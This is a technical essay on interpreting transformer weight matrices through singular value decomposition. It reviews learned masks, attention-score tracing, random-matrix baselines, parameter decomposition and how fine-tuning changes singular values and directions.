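For QK matrices, the mask simply multiplies the singular value. For the others, it mixes two inputs. Each prompt has a corrupted version, a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer. If x is the input from the original prompt and x′ the input from the corrupted one, the masked matrix outputs

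Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ (mₖ x + (1 − mₖ) x′)

A direction with a mask of 1 works normally. A direction with a mask of 0 still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a value from the wrong prompt. This keeps the inputs to later layers close to normal, whereas deleting the direction might not.

The training procedure minimises

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σₖ mₖ

The first term is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model, p, and those of the masked model, p_M. It is zero when the two are identical. The second term penalizes the total size of the masks, which pushes a direction's mask towards zero unless keeping the direction reduces the KL divergence by more than it adds to the penalty. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the procedure will give up to remove more directions.

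Ahmad and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the pronoun task, it has to complete a sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
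|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is how often the masked model's top answer is the same as the full model's. A changed answer can still be correct, because the greater-than task accepts any ending later than the start year. If the full model correctly outputs 28 and the masked model outputs 41, both answers are correct but they don't match. The exact match of 0.33 is low, but without an accuracy figure, we can't tell how many of the changed answers were wrong.

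The result in the first row is also less compact than it sounds. The matrices have about 37,000 nonzero singular directions in total, so removing 91% leaves around 3,200, and accuracy still drops by nine percentage points. It would be hard to read that many directions and explain how they work together. The pronoun task needs fewer, about 1,200.

### Large directions that the task ignores

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks gave a substantially lower KL divergence than keeping either the directions with the largest singular values or random directions. They don't give figures for this comparison, and the masks had an advantage because they were trained to lower this measure. Still, the finding agrees with the result for inhibition heads, where keeping the strongest term left almost none of the effect.

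One OV direction in the last layer has a large singular value and a word list that fits the pronoun task, but it barely helps the model choose between "he" and "she". Its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of any other direction the researchers list for the task, and its word list consists of "herself", "Her", "her" and similar words. Its activation, the amount of the read direction in the head's input, averages 0.755 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that call for "she". It therefore pushes towards feminine words by almost the same amount on both, and its mask is practically zero. Another feminine direction has a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation changes from −0.273 on "he" prompts to 0.652 on "she" prompts, and its mask is 1.

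A mask near zero means that using a direction's value from the corrupted prompt does little harm, but the direction may still have an effect. The large direction writes nearly the same thing on every prompt, so swapping its value changes little, but deleting it could shift the model's balance between "he" and "she". The masks therefore pick out directions that distinguish between the prompts of a task, and may discard ones that the model relies on for every prompt.

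### Several functions in one head

Earlier work had described head 9.6 as a mover head that attends to names and copies them. Ahmad and colleagues looked at how separate terms of its QK matrix contribute to its attention scores, and described three of them:

| Rank in the SVD | Pattern in the attention scores | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | very high for the first token of the prompt | 0.53 |
| 7 | positive for names, negative for actions | 0.64 |
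| 28 | high for names, especially when first mentioned | 0.97 |

The first term scores the first token 20 to 25 times as high as later tokens. It does this in other tasks too, and several other heads have a similar term. This may be part of an attention sink, where heads place unneeded attention.

The seventh term separates participants from actions. Names score 3.52 on average, and action words score −4.44. In one sentence about Jerry and Mary, the names score 2.87 and 2.78, while "went" and "gave" score −4.33 and −4.17.

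The twenty-eighth term has the highest mask of the three, although it is by far the weakest. The researchers interpret it as entity salience, meaning how prominent a person is in the sentence. In one example, "Kevin" scores 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 at its second, while "the" scores 0.50. But "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin", so the label doesn't fit everything the term responds to.

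The researchers based these descriptions on scores and didn't change any of the three terms to test whether the head behaved as described. Their data on other heads show why that test would have been useful. In the greater-than task, one term of head 9.1 gives its highest score to the year token in 90.9% of prompts but has a mask close to zero, while another does so in only 72.7% and has a mask of 1. In head 10.0, a term that supposedly favours the correct name does so in 54% to 59% of cases, when chance would give 50%.

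### Swapping "he" and "she"

For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues did intervene. They selected OV directions with gendered word lists and high masks, and recorded each one's average activation on "he" prompts and on "she" prompts. They then replaced the activation on each prompt with the average for the opposite gender. In column notation, if a direction's activation is a and the opposite average is a′, they added

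(a′ − a) σ u

to the final residual vector, just before the model computes its logits. They also tried multiplying this change by various factors.

| Change multiplied by | Lead of "he" on "he" prompts | Switched to "she" | Lead of "she" on "she" prompts | Switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
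| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

Each lead is the difference between the logits of the two pronouns. Ahmad and colleagues emphasise the near-total reversals, but those require amplification. The row with a multiplier of 1 is the most informative because it uses activations of a size that the model produces. In that row, swapping the directions reversed most answers on "he" prompts but hardly any on "she" prompts.

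These few directions account for a sizeable part of the model's gender distinction, but something else in the model must account for the rest. The logit difference changes by 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37 between an average "he" prompt and an average "she" prompt. The unamplified swap moves it by 3.63 on "he" prompts and 1.83 on "she" prompts, or about 68% and 34% of that change.

The larger multipliers are weaker evidence, because adding enough of a direction with a feminine word list right before the unembedding will raise the logit of "she" anyway. The change comes after the last layer, so the test also leaves out any effect the directions have through later heads and MLPs.

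Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. It studies each matrix separately, so it can miss functions that depend on several heads. It also assumes that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines, which they say lacks formal justification. The masks can only rescale directions that the SVD has already fixed, so if a function lies between two of them, the procedure must keep both or lose part of the function. They tested the method only on GPT-2 small, using standard tasks. They also say that the masks don't fully establish what each direction causes. If a set of masks reproduces the model's answers, the remaining directions are sufficient for the task, but a different set might work just as well.

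### Tracing an attention score to its sources

Both studies look for directions that matter across a set of prompts. Another approach is to take one attention weight on one prompt and work out what produced it.

The SVD of a head's QK matrix splits an attention score into terms σₖ(uₖᵀx_i)(vₖᵀx_j), where x_i is the residual vector at the attending position and x_j the one at the attended position. Because x_i is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs at that position, each term splits further into one contribution from the embedding and one from each earlier head and MLP. For the mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, this gives about 7,500 contributions on the attending side, which add up exactly to the score. One can split x_j in the same way.

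*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used the SVD of QK matrices to trace the indirect object circuit in GPT-2. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a related method that chose the components and the directions separately, and approximated the softmax with a linear function. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined this into a method called ACC++, which uses the combinations and the actual softmax:

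1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. List the contributions of all combinations of earlier components and singular directions.
3. Estimate how much each contribution raises the attention weight.
4. Remove the most important ones in order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The third step has to include every token the head could attend to, because a contribution that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the attention weights. This step uses integrated gradients, which scales the scores up from zero to their actual values and averages each contribution's effect on the attention weight along the way. For the indirect object task, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight a token would get if attention were spread evenly.

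The method traces a whole circuit by starting with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer, then repeating the procedure for each head it finds, working back towards the input. This needs only a single run of the model. On the indirect object task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small has 154 connections, compared with 639 for the earlier method. In Gemma-2 2B, it has 215 instead of 7,086. On all the tasks tested, most signals use just one singular direction.

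The method also works in models with rotary position encoding. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the token vectors instead of the QK matrix, so each head needs only one SVD. The singular directions are fixed for the transformed vectors, but the corresponding directions in the original residual stream still change with position.

Removing the signals lowers the attention weight by construction, but it need not change the model's answer. On the indirect object task, removing them changed performance more than removing random signals did, even though the residual vectors before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

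They also had a language model describe each signal from the text where it was strongest, and had a second model judge whether the description fitted those examples better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description can pass without being precise.

### Why circuits differ between prompts

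Franco and colleagues traced circuits for up to 3,000 indirect object prompts, keeping those that the model answered correctly. The prompts used 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M they grouped mostly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither name order nor wording explained the differences well. The groups were generally easier to separate when the researchers recorded which singular direction each connection used, rather than only the heads and MLPs involved.

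The mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden, where Jack gives a basketball to someone the model must name. The correct name, "Kelly", comes second, and four heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final word, "to", so the mover head attends to "Kelly". This can't work when the correct name comes first, and the circuit then relies on more general signals about repeated and parallel structures.

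The combined signals reaching the mover head's query in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that changing the sign of an inhibition direction made the mover head avoid the other name. Some of the difference between the two circuits may therefore come from one channel carrying opposite values rather than from two separate mechanisms.

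A direction's role can also depend on the language. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used mostly the same heads and MLPs. The signals between these components grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and were more similar for more closely related languages. Four languages give only six pairs to compare, so the researchers consider the similarity pattern suggestive.

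This limits what one can conclude from an average over prompts. If GPT-2 uses one set of signals when the correct name is first and another when it is second, a mask trained on both kinds of prompt has to keep both sets, even though GPT-2 uses only one of them for each prompt. And a direction that seems unimportant on average may be essential for some prompts.

The traces depend on a threshold set by rule of thumb, and a lower threshold gives larger circuits. The method explains why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal.

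## Whether singular directions are the units a model uses

Interventions can show which singular directions matter for a task, but not whether they are the right pieces to divide a matrix into. Interpreting a model through an SVD means assuming that its working parts are perpendicular and that the strongest matter most. Some results fit these assumptions. Several connections in the circuit for the John and Mary task run through a single singular term, and most of the signals that Franco and colleagues traced use one singular direction. But an SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even if the model's own parts overlap, so an effect along one direction could come from a mixture of parts.

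### Comparing trained matrices with random ones

Training usually starts from weight matrices of independent random numbers. An SVD of such a matrix still gives a ranked list, although the ranking means nothing. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes what its singular values look like. If the matrix is large, with sides m and n (m being the shorter) and entries of standard deviation s, nearly all of them lie between

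s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

For a square matrix, this range starts at zero. Many MLP matrices are four times as long as they are wide, and their range is 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n. An untrained matrix of that shape therefore has no singular values near zero, so any that appear later come from training.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared this range with the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the range. Many of the MLP matrices had some above it and some below, as did Llama's key and value matrices, which aren't square because several heads share them. The singular values of the attention output matrices mostly fell inside the range.

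The researchers then checked whether the unusual singular values belonged to directions that also stand out in the model's activations. They computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs on ordinary text and took the cosine between each read direction v and the closest eigenvector of that matrix. In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, the cosine was above 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and much lower for those in between. For random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be roughly 0.1. But the closest eigenvector may be one along which the inputs barely vary, so a high cosine doesn't show that the direction accounts for much of the variation in the inputs.

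A matrix that looks random may still contain learned structure. In one layer of Pythia, the attention output matrix aligned with its inputs after the first 1,000 training steps, and the alignment later faded. The law also describes one matrix at a time, while a head's behaviour depends on products of matrices. If W_O is random and W_V is its transpose, each looks random by itself, but together they copy the head's input. A product therefore needs its own baseline. For the QK matrix, the blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses a baseline based on the product of two random matrices.

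A matrix that looks random can still be important. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when they trained every layer. In both classifiers, they then set singular values in those two layers to zero until 80% of their total was gone. The fully trained classifier still scored 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the random matrices.

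### Removing the small singular values

The same researchers tested which singular values matter in the language model Pythia. They ranked each matrix's singular values by size and split them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth made predictions substantially worse for every type. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups of smaller singular values did less damage, as people assume when they interpret a matrix through its SVD.

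The MLP matrices did not follow this pattern. Removing the smallest tenth of their singular values hurt the model more than removing a tenth from the middle. A direction with a small singular value can matter this much if typical inputs have large components along it.

Fine-tuning seemed to make the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes/no questions, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation across five random seeds. When they fine-tuned it first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. According to the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

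The experiment by Staats and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusions that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values and that pruning these values could undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning could repair the damage from pruning done before it but not after it, so the two results could differ even if fine-tuning changed the whole spectrum equally. Accuracy on yes/no questions is also a poor proxy for safety training.

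The results make it risky to discard the small terms of an MLP matrix without examining them. A better rule would be to keep the terms whose singular values are above or below the range expected for a random matrix. This rule would still miss some useful terms, since the terms that carry the signal between heads in GPT-2's John and Mary circuit are not the strongest in their heads.

QK matrices have a different problem because their singular values decline slowly. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) measured this in five models. In the three with a head dimension of 128, the median head needed 66 to 75 terms to reach 90% of its squared norm. (If all 128 singular values were equal, it would need 116.) The attention scores these heads computed on text needed only 10 or 11 terms of their own SVD to reach 90%. So the heads use a small part of their capacity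 on text, but the singular values of the weights don't show which part. Near-ties are also likely to be common because so many singular values are similar in size.

### Learning the components instead

Unlike SVD, parameter decomposition does not require a matrix's components to be perpendicular. It trains components that add up to the original weights, with the aim that as many as possible can be removed on any given input without harming the output. If a model's answer to a question about the sky doesn't depend on stored facts about chess, deleting the components that store those facts should leave the answer unchanged.

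Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted an alternative to methods that decompose activations, such as sparse autoencoders, because it is unclear how to get from the directions those methods find to the mechanisms behind them. They also say that SVD can't identify mechanisms in superposition and is limited to single layers, while a mechanism may span several. Each of their components is a full set of weights for the whole network. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps the top few, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. An added penalty favours low-rank components. The method worked on toy models, but every component took as much memory as the original network, and the researchers had to guess in advance how many components each input needs.

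Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by splitting each matrix separately into components of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

This decomposition resembles an SVD, but the vectors don't have to be perpendicular and the number of components, C, can exceed the rank of W. A second network predicts how important each component is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A component with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Another penalty pushes every g towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues' learned masks are similar, but they can only rescale directions an SVD has already chosen.

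In one test, a toy model represented five features in two dimensions. An SVD of its 2 by 5 matrix gives only two pairs of directions, too few for five features. The stochastic method used five of its 20 available components, and these matched the matrix's five columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000.

The method can't find individual features in a matrix that treats them all alike. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix into the model's two-dimensional bottleneck, the method split the matrix into two components, although five features pass through it. The model needs both components on nearly every input, so together they form one mechanism. An SVD of the matrix would also return two arbitrary directions, but it wouldn't show that the model needs them together.

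In another toy model, the earlier version of parameter decomposition divided an MLP's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature, while the stochastic version found a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the second result is right, but they had been unsure what to expect, so the true components aren't always obvious even in a model built for testing.

### From toy models to a language model

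*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* is an early application to transformers, and its test cases include a toy induction model with a 16-dimensional residual stream. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Most of the main contributors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses random removals as before, but also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most and trains the components to withstand it.

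VPD's second new penalty applies to components that the model needs often. Without it, a single component sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when the input lay along v and the other when it lay along −v. A singular direction whose word lists have different themes at its two ends could also be doing two unrelated jobs.

About 10,000 components were in use across the model's 24 weight matrices, and an average token needed 205 of them. To check that the number in use reflected the model rather than the settings, the researchers varied the number of available components by a factor of eight. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A similar check isn't possible with an SVD, because the size and rank of a matrix fix the number of terms.

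Keeping only the important components for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training, so the decomposition leaves out a lot of what it learned later. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unimportant components can also change the output substantially. A 20-step search for the most harmful removals produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 160-step search produced a divergence of 25. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search, but they expect theirs could be much more robust.

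### What VPD found in attention layers

The researchers looked most closely at the second attention layer, which has six heads of dimension 128. A separate SVD of each head's QK matrix could produce up to 768 terms in total. VPD used only 15 query components and 48 key components for the whole layer. Most of these components had substantial weight in more than one head.

A query component and a key component affect attention as a pair. Three of the query–key pairs involve verbs such as "is" and "seems" or a query component that is active on almost every token:

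| Query component responds to | Key component responds to | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| almost every token | almost every token | attends to the last few tokens |
| almost every token | punctuation, newlines and words such as "the" | attends to earlier boundaries in the text |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "it" | detects phrases such as "it is" |

The first pair makes several heads at once behave like previous-token heads. When the researchers removed this pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had shown much of it. Someone analysing one head at a time would find the strongest of these heads but could easily miss that the others contribute to the same behaviour.

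The verb component also pairs with another key component, which responds to "there", "here" and, less strongly, "it". This is a case that an SVD would handle badly. If a head matches one query direction q with two key directions k₁ and k₂, its QK matrix contains

q k₁ᵀ + q k₂ᵀ = q (k₁ + k₂)ᵀ

The right-hand side has rank one, so an SVD of this part gives a single term that merges the two key directions. VPD can separate them because some inputs need only one of them. The separation is incomplete, since both key components respond to "it", and the verbs sometimes attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

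None of this proves that VPD's components are the model's true units. Bushnaq and colleagues compare them mainly with transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a wider network with few units active at a time. A language model could spot a text that didn't belong among a component's example texts about as reliably as it could for an ordinary transcoder's units. This suggests that the components are readable, but it doesn't show how much better they are than singular directions.

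In *SVD and VPD*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) ran both methods on one model with 13 billion parameters. An SVD of the weight change from instruction tuning found a write direction in an early MLP that had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction already known from activations. The VPD run can't confirm or refute this because it stopped after less than a quarter of the planned steps, it decomposed the full weights instead of the change, and its figures for that layer come from a different matrix.

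### Models that are easier to decompose

Another option is to change the model so that its weights are easier to read. A bilinear MLP has no activation function. It computes two linear functions of its input, multiplies their matching entries, and applies an output matrix. For any write direction u, the amount it writes is then xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix that depends only on u and the weights. If B has eigenvectors e_k and eigenvalues λ_k, then

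amount written along u = Σ_k λ_k (e_kᵀx)²

This holds exactly for every input, which is why other researchers have been able to interpret such layers from their weights despite the nonlinearity, as Braun and colleagues note. An ordinary MLP has no equivalent formula.

An exact formula can still break the layer into pieces that are hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies feature x₁ by feature x₂, so it responds only when both are present. The eigenvectors are the directions of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. Neither direction is one of the features, and the reader has to work out that the two terms combine as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² to give x₁x₂.

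Weight-sparse transformers offer a more direct solution. Training forces most of their weights to be exactly zero. Rotating the residual stream would fill in those zeros, so the individual coordinates have a meaning they lack in ordinary models, and a person can try to interpret single weights without a decomposition. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) tested this by having a language model describe when a given weight matters and checking the description on new text. It found 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones. Neither approach helps with a model already trained in the usual way.

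### When an SVD is enough

For ordinary models, the choice between SVD and parameter decomposition depends partly on how much compute each method needs. Going by the sizes Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts importance in VPD has over 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to larger models, up to Qwen3 8B, and trains it on 2 billion tokens. bigsnarfdude reports that the SVD on the 13-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes without a GPU.

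SVD is a sensible first pass when a few singular values are well separated from their neighbours and from the range expected for a random matrix, as the first one was in the small model that finds the largest number. It also suits questions about a whole subspace, such as whether one head can read what another writes. In both cases, an intervention can then test whether the model uses those directions or that subspace.

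SVD is much less suitable for separating overlapping features or tracing a mechanism that several heads share. It is also a weak way to rule out a mechanism. A matrix whose top singular directions look harmless may still contain a harmful mechanism that has a small singular value or is spread over many singular directions.

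## How fine-tuning changes the singular values and directions

An SVD of a weight difference is easiest to interpret when fine-tuning has made a large change along a few directions. LoRA limits the change to a few directions because its adapter has a low rank. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and researchers disagree about how concentrated its changes are, partly because they measure different things.

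### Three measurements that can disagree

Some researchers decompose ΔW, which shows how many directions the update uses. Others compare the singular values of W before and after fine-tuning, or measure how far its singular directions have rotated. The table shows three made-up changes to the toy head from earlier, with OV = 5·u₁v₁ᵀ + 1·u₂v₂ᵀ.

| Change | Singular values of ΔW | New singular values of W | Directions of W |
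|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrix by 1.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 5.5 and 1.1 | unchanged |
| Turn u₁ and u₂ by 10 degrees in their plane | 0.87 and 0.17 | 5 and 1 | both u's turn, both v's stay |
| Add 6·u₃v₃ᵀ, with new perpendicular directions | 6 | 6, 5 and 1 | old ones stay, a new pair comes first |

Adding the new term leaves both old directions unchanged but moves each down one place in the ranking. Someone who compared the old and new directions rank by rank would find cosine similarities of zero and might conclude that every direction had rotated.

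Small updates usually turn directions much more than they change singular values. An update ΔW can be split into the amounts uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ, one for each pair of an old write direction uᵢ and an old read direction vⱼ. To a first approximation, σᵢ changes by uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ, so only the amounts with i = j affect the singular values, and the rest turn the directions. If ΔW were a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise, the amounts with i = j would make up only about 1/4,096 of its squared norm. Finding that the directions turned while the singular values barely changed therefore doesn't, by itself, distinguish learning from noise.

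### Principal angles

When singular values are nearly tied, comparing single directions is unreliable, so it is safer to compare the subspaces spanned by the top k directions. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until there are k angles. If the columns of U and U′ are the top k write directions before and after training, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of these angles.

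If training rotates u₁ and u₂ by 45 degrees within the plane they span, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its old direction. The plane is unchanged, so both principal angles between the old and new planes are zero. If training instead tilts the plane by 30 degrees around a line within it, the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees.

In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) average the squared cosines of the angles over the top 32 read directions and the top 32 write directions to get one score. A score of 1 means that training preserved both the read and write subspaces. Two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would score about 32/768, or 0.04. If k, the number of directions compared, equals the full width of a square matrix of full rank, the subspaces before and after training are both the whole space, so every angle is zero regardless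 of how training changed the matrix.

### Concentrated and spread-out updates

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain and colleagues argued that it changes MLP weights only slightly, in a way that moves unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, the set of directions that the weight matrix maps to zero. This suggests that a small ΔW can change a model's behaviour, though the update can still be spread over many directions.

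Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued more directly, in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, that fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a low-dimensional subspace. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 170,000 common-sense questions and decomposed query, key, value and MLP matrices from randomly chosen layers. The largest singular values had grown, while the rest had hardly changed. The top singular directions were nearly perpendicular to the original top directions, while the lower ones were very similar to the original lower directions.

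They measured W rather than ΔW, so they did not show how many directions the update uses. They also compared each direction only with the one at the same rank. If the top few directions had only swapped ranks, their similarities would also be close to zero, so principal angles would be a better test. Si and colleagues based a fine-tuning method on this finding, and it did well on several benchmarks. This is weak support for the finding, because the version they ran rescales a block of W's raw entries, which isn't the same as rescaling its top singular directions.

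In a much larger model, by contrast, the weight difference was spread across many singular values. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. One version was rewarded only if its program passed every test. Another had to pass only the tests with small inputs, so slow programs could also earn the reward. In the difference between these two versions, the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of each matrix's squared norm, and even the top fifth accounted for less than 80%.

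The weight change is more concentrated than noise, since the top ten directions of a random square matrix of this size would hold about 1%. But reading only the top ten directions per matrix would miss most of the change. Bulut's full fine-tunes of a much smaller model were similarly spread out.

Zheng and colleagues subtracted one fine-tuned model from another, rather than a base model from a fine-tuned one. This cancels whatever both models learned in the same way but leaves the chance effects of each training run. The change from the base model could therefore be more concentrated than the difference they measured.

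A weight difference can have a simple effect even when no small set of singular directions accounts for most of its size. Zheng and colleagues added multiples of the whole difference between two trained versions to the weights, going past both versions. Moving the weights one way made the model write fewer programs that ran out of time or memory and more that gave wrong answers, and moving them the other way did the opposite. Going past the strict version by the full difference also made the model's correct programs 1.14 times as fast on average. The difference thus mainly controls a trade-off between these two kinds of failure.

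How much a layer changed was also a poor guide to its effect on the behaviour. Nearly all of the 64 layers changed by about the same amount, but when the researchers swapped layers between the two versions, the middle 32 accounted for the whole shift in behaviour, and the first 16 and last 16 had almost no effect.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA often changes the top of a matrix's ranking in a way that full fine-tuning does not. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found new directions with large singular values that resemble none of the old ones, and called them intruder dimensions. A singular direction y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

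|cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε for every singular direction xᵢ of the original matrix

where ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Because each new direction is compared with all the old ones, a change of order doesn't create false intruders.

An intruder may be a new combination of many old directions, so it need not lie outside the space they span. In a 4,096-dimensional space, for example, an equal mixture of all 4,096 old directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

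Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the top ten directions of each matrix. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruders after LoRA fine-tuning at ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. A LoRA adapter of rank 2,048, trained on mathematics, had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning.

The algebra makes this plausible. If a rank-one update has a Frobenius norm of 10, its single singular value is 10, which may be large enough to rank among W's largest. If an update with the same norm were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each singular value would be about 0.16. Rank isn't the only cause. Higher learning rates and a fixed scaling constant also produced more intruders, and with the fixed constant even very high-rank adapters had them.

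The researchers then tested what the intruders do. In each matrix, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and directions u and v, and multiplied its singular value by λ:

W_new = W_fine-tuned + (λ − 1) σ u vᵀ

For Llama 2 7B with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, scaling down the intruders with λ = 0.3 lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%. It also removed a third of the forgetting, which is the increase in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. Scaling down old directions with similar singular values increased forgetting. The intruders therefore contributed specifically to forgetting, and the model did not need them at full strength for the task.

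The most noticeable new direction in a fine-tuned matrix may reflect a side effect of training more than the skill the model learned. In RoBERTa, an older language model, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the task. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

After training on one task, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. Each task also added its own intruders, so decomposing the total weight difference after such a sequence would show intruders from several tasks together.

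### Whether turning or rescaling matters more

Two studies from 2025 argue that fine-tuning works mainly by rotating the singular directions, and that changes to the singular values contribute little. Their measurements are useful, but their interventions are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with two versions trained from it. One was trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), and the other was trained to reason at length using a larger model's written reasoning (distillation). In both versions, training multiplied the main singular values in each layer by nearly the same factor. In the reasoning model, this factor was noticeably larger for the attention output matrices.

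To test whether the singular values mattered, He and Cao replaced the fine-tuned models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy barely changed on school mathematics problems (85.1% to 85.6%), but it fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on harder mathematics problems and from 30.4% to 26.0% on a set of difficult science questions. The reasoning model improved on all four tests, but its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the change may just have helped it finish within the limit. The exact singular values therefore matter somewhat, but much less than one might expect.

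They also found that the read and write directions had turned in almost the same way. If Q is a rotation and α a constant, the new matrix is roughly

W_new ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

where U and V hold the old write and read directions and Σ the old singular values. When He and Cao put the base model's directions back on one side of each attention matrix and left the other side as it was, the model produced gibberish. Applying the matching rotation restored most of its accuracy. They concluded that these coordinated rotations are the core of post-training.

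Near-ties between singular values offer a simpler explanation. Even a tiny update can mix directions whose singular values are nearly equal. It mixes the u's and v's in nearly the same way, so the matrix barely changes, but combining the new u's with the old v's pairs each output direction with the wrong input direction. Arbitrary sign flips cause the same problem. A model could therefore break in this test even if it had learned nothing from fine-tuning. Repeating the test after adding a little random noise to the base model would show how much of the damage comes from these effects.

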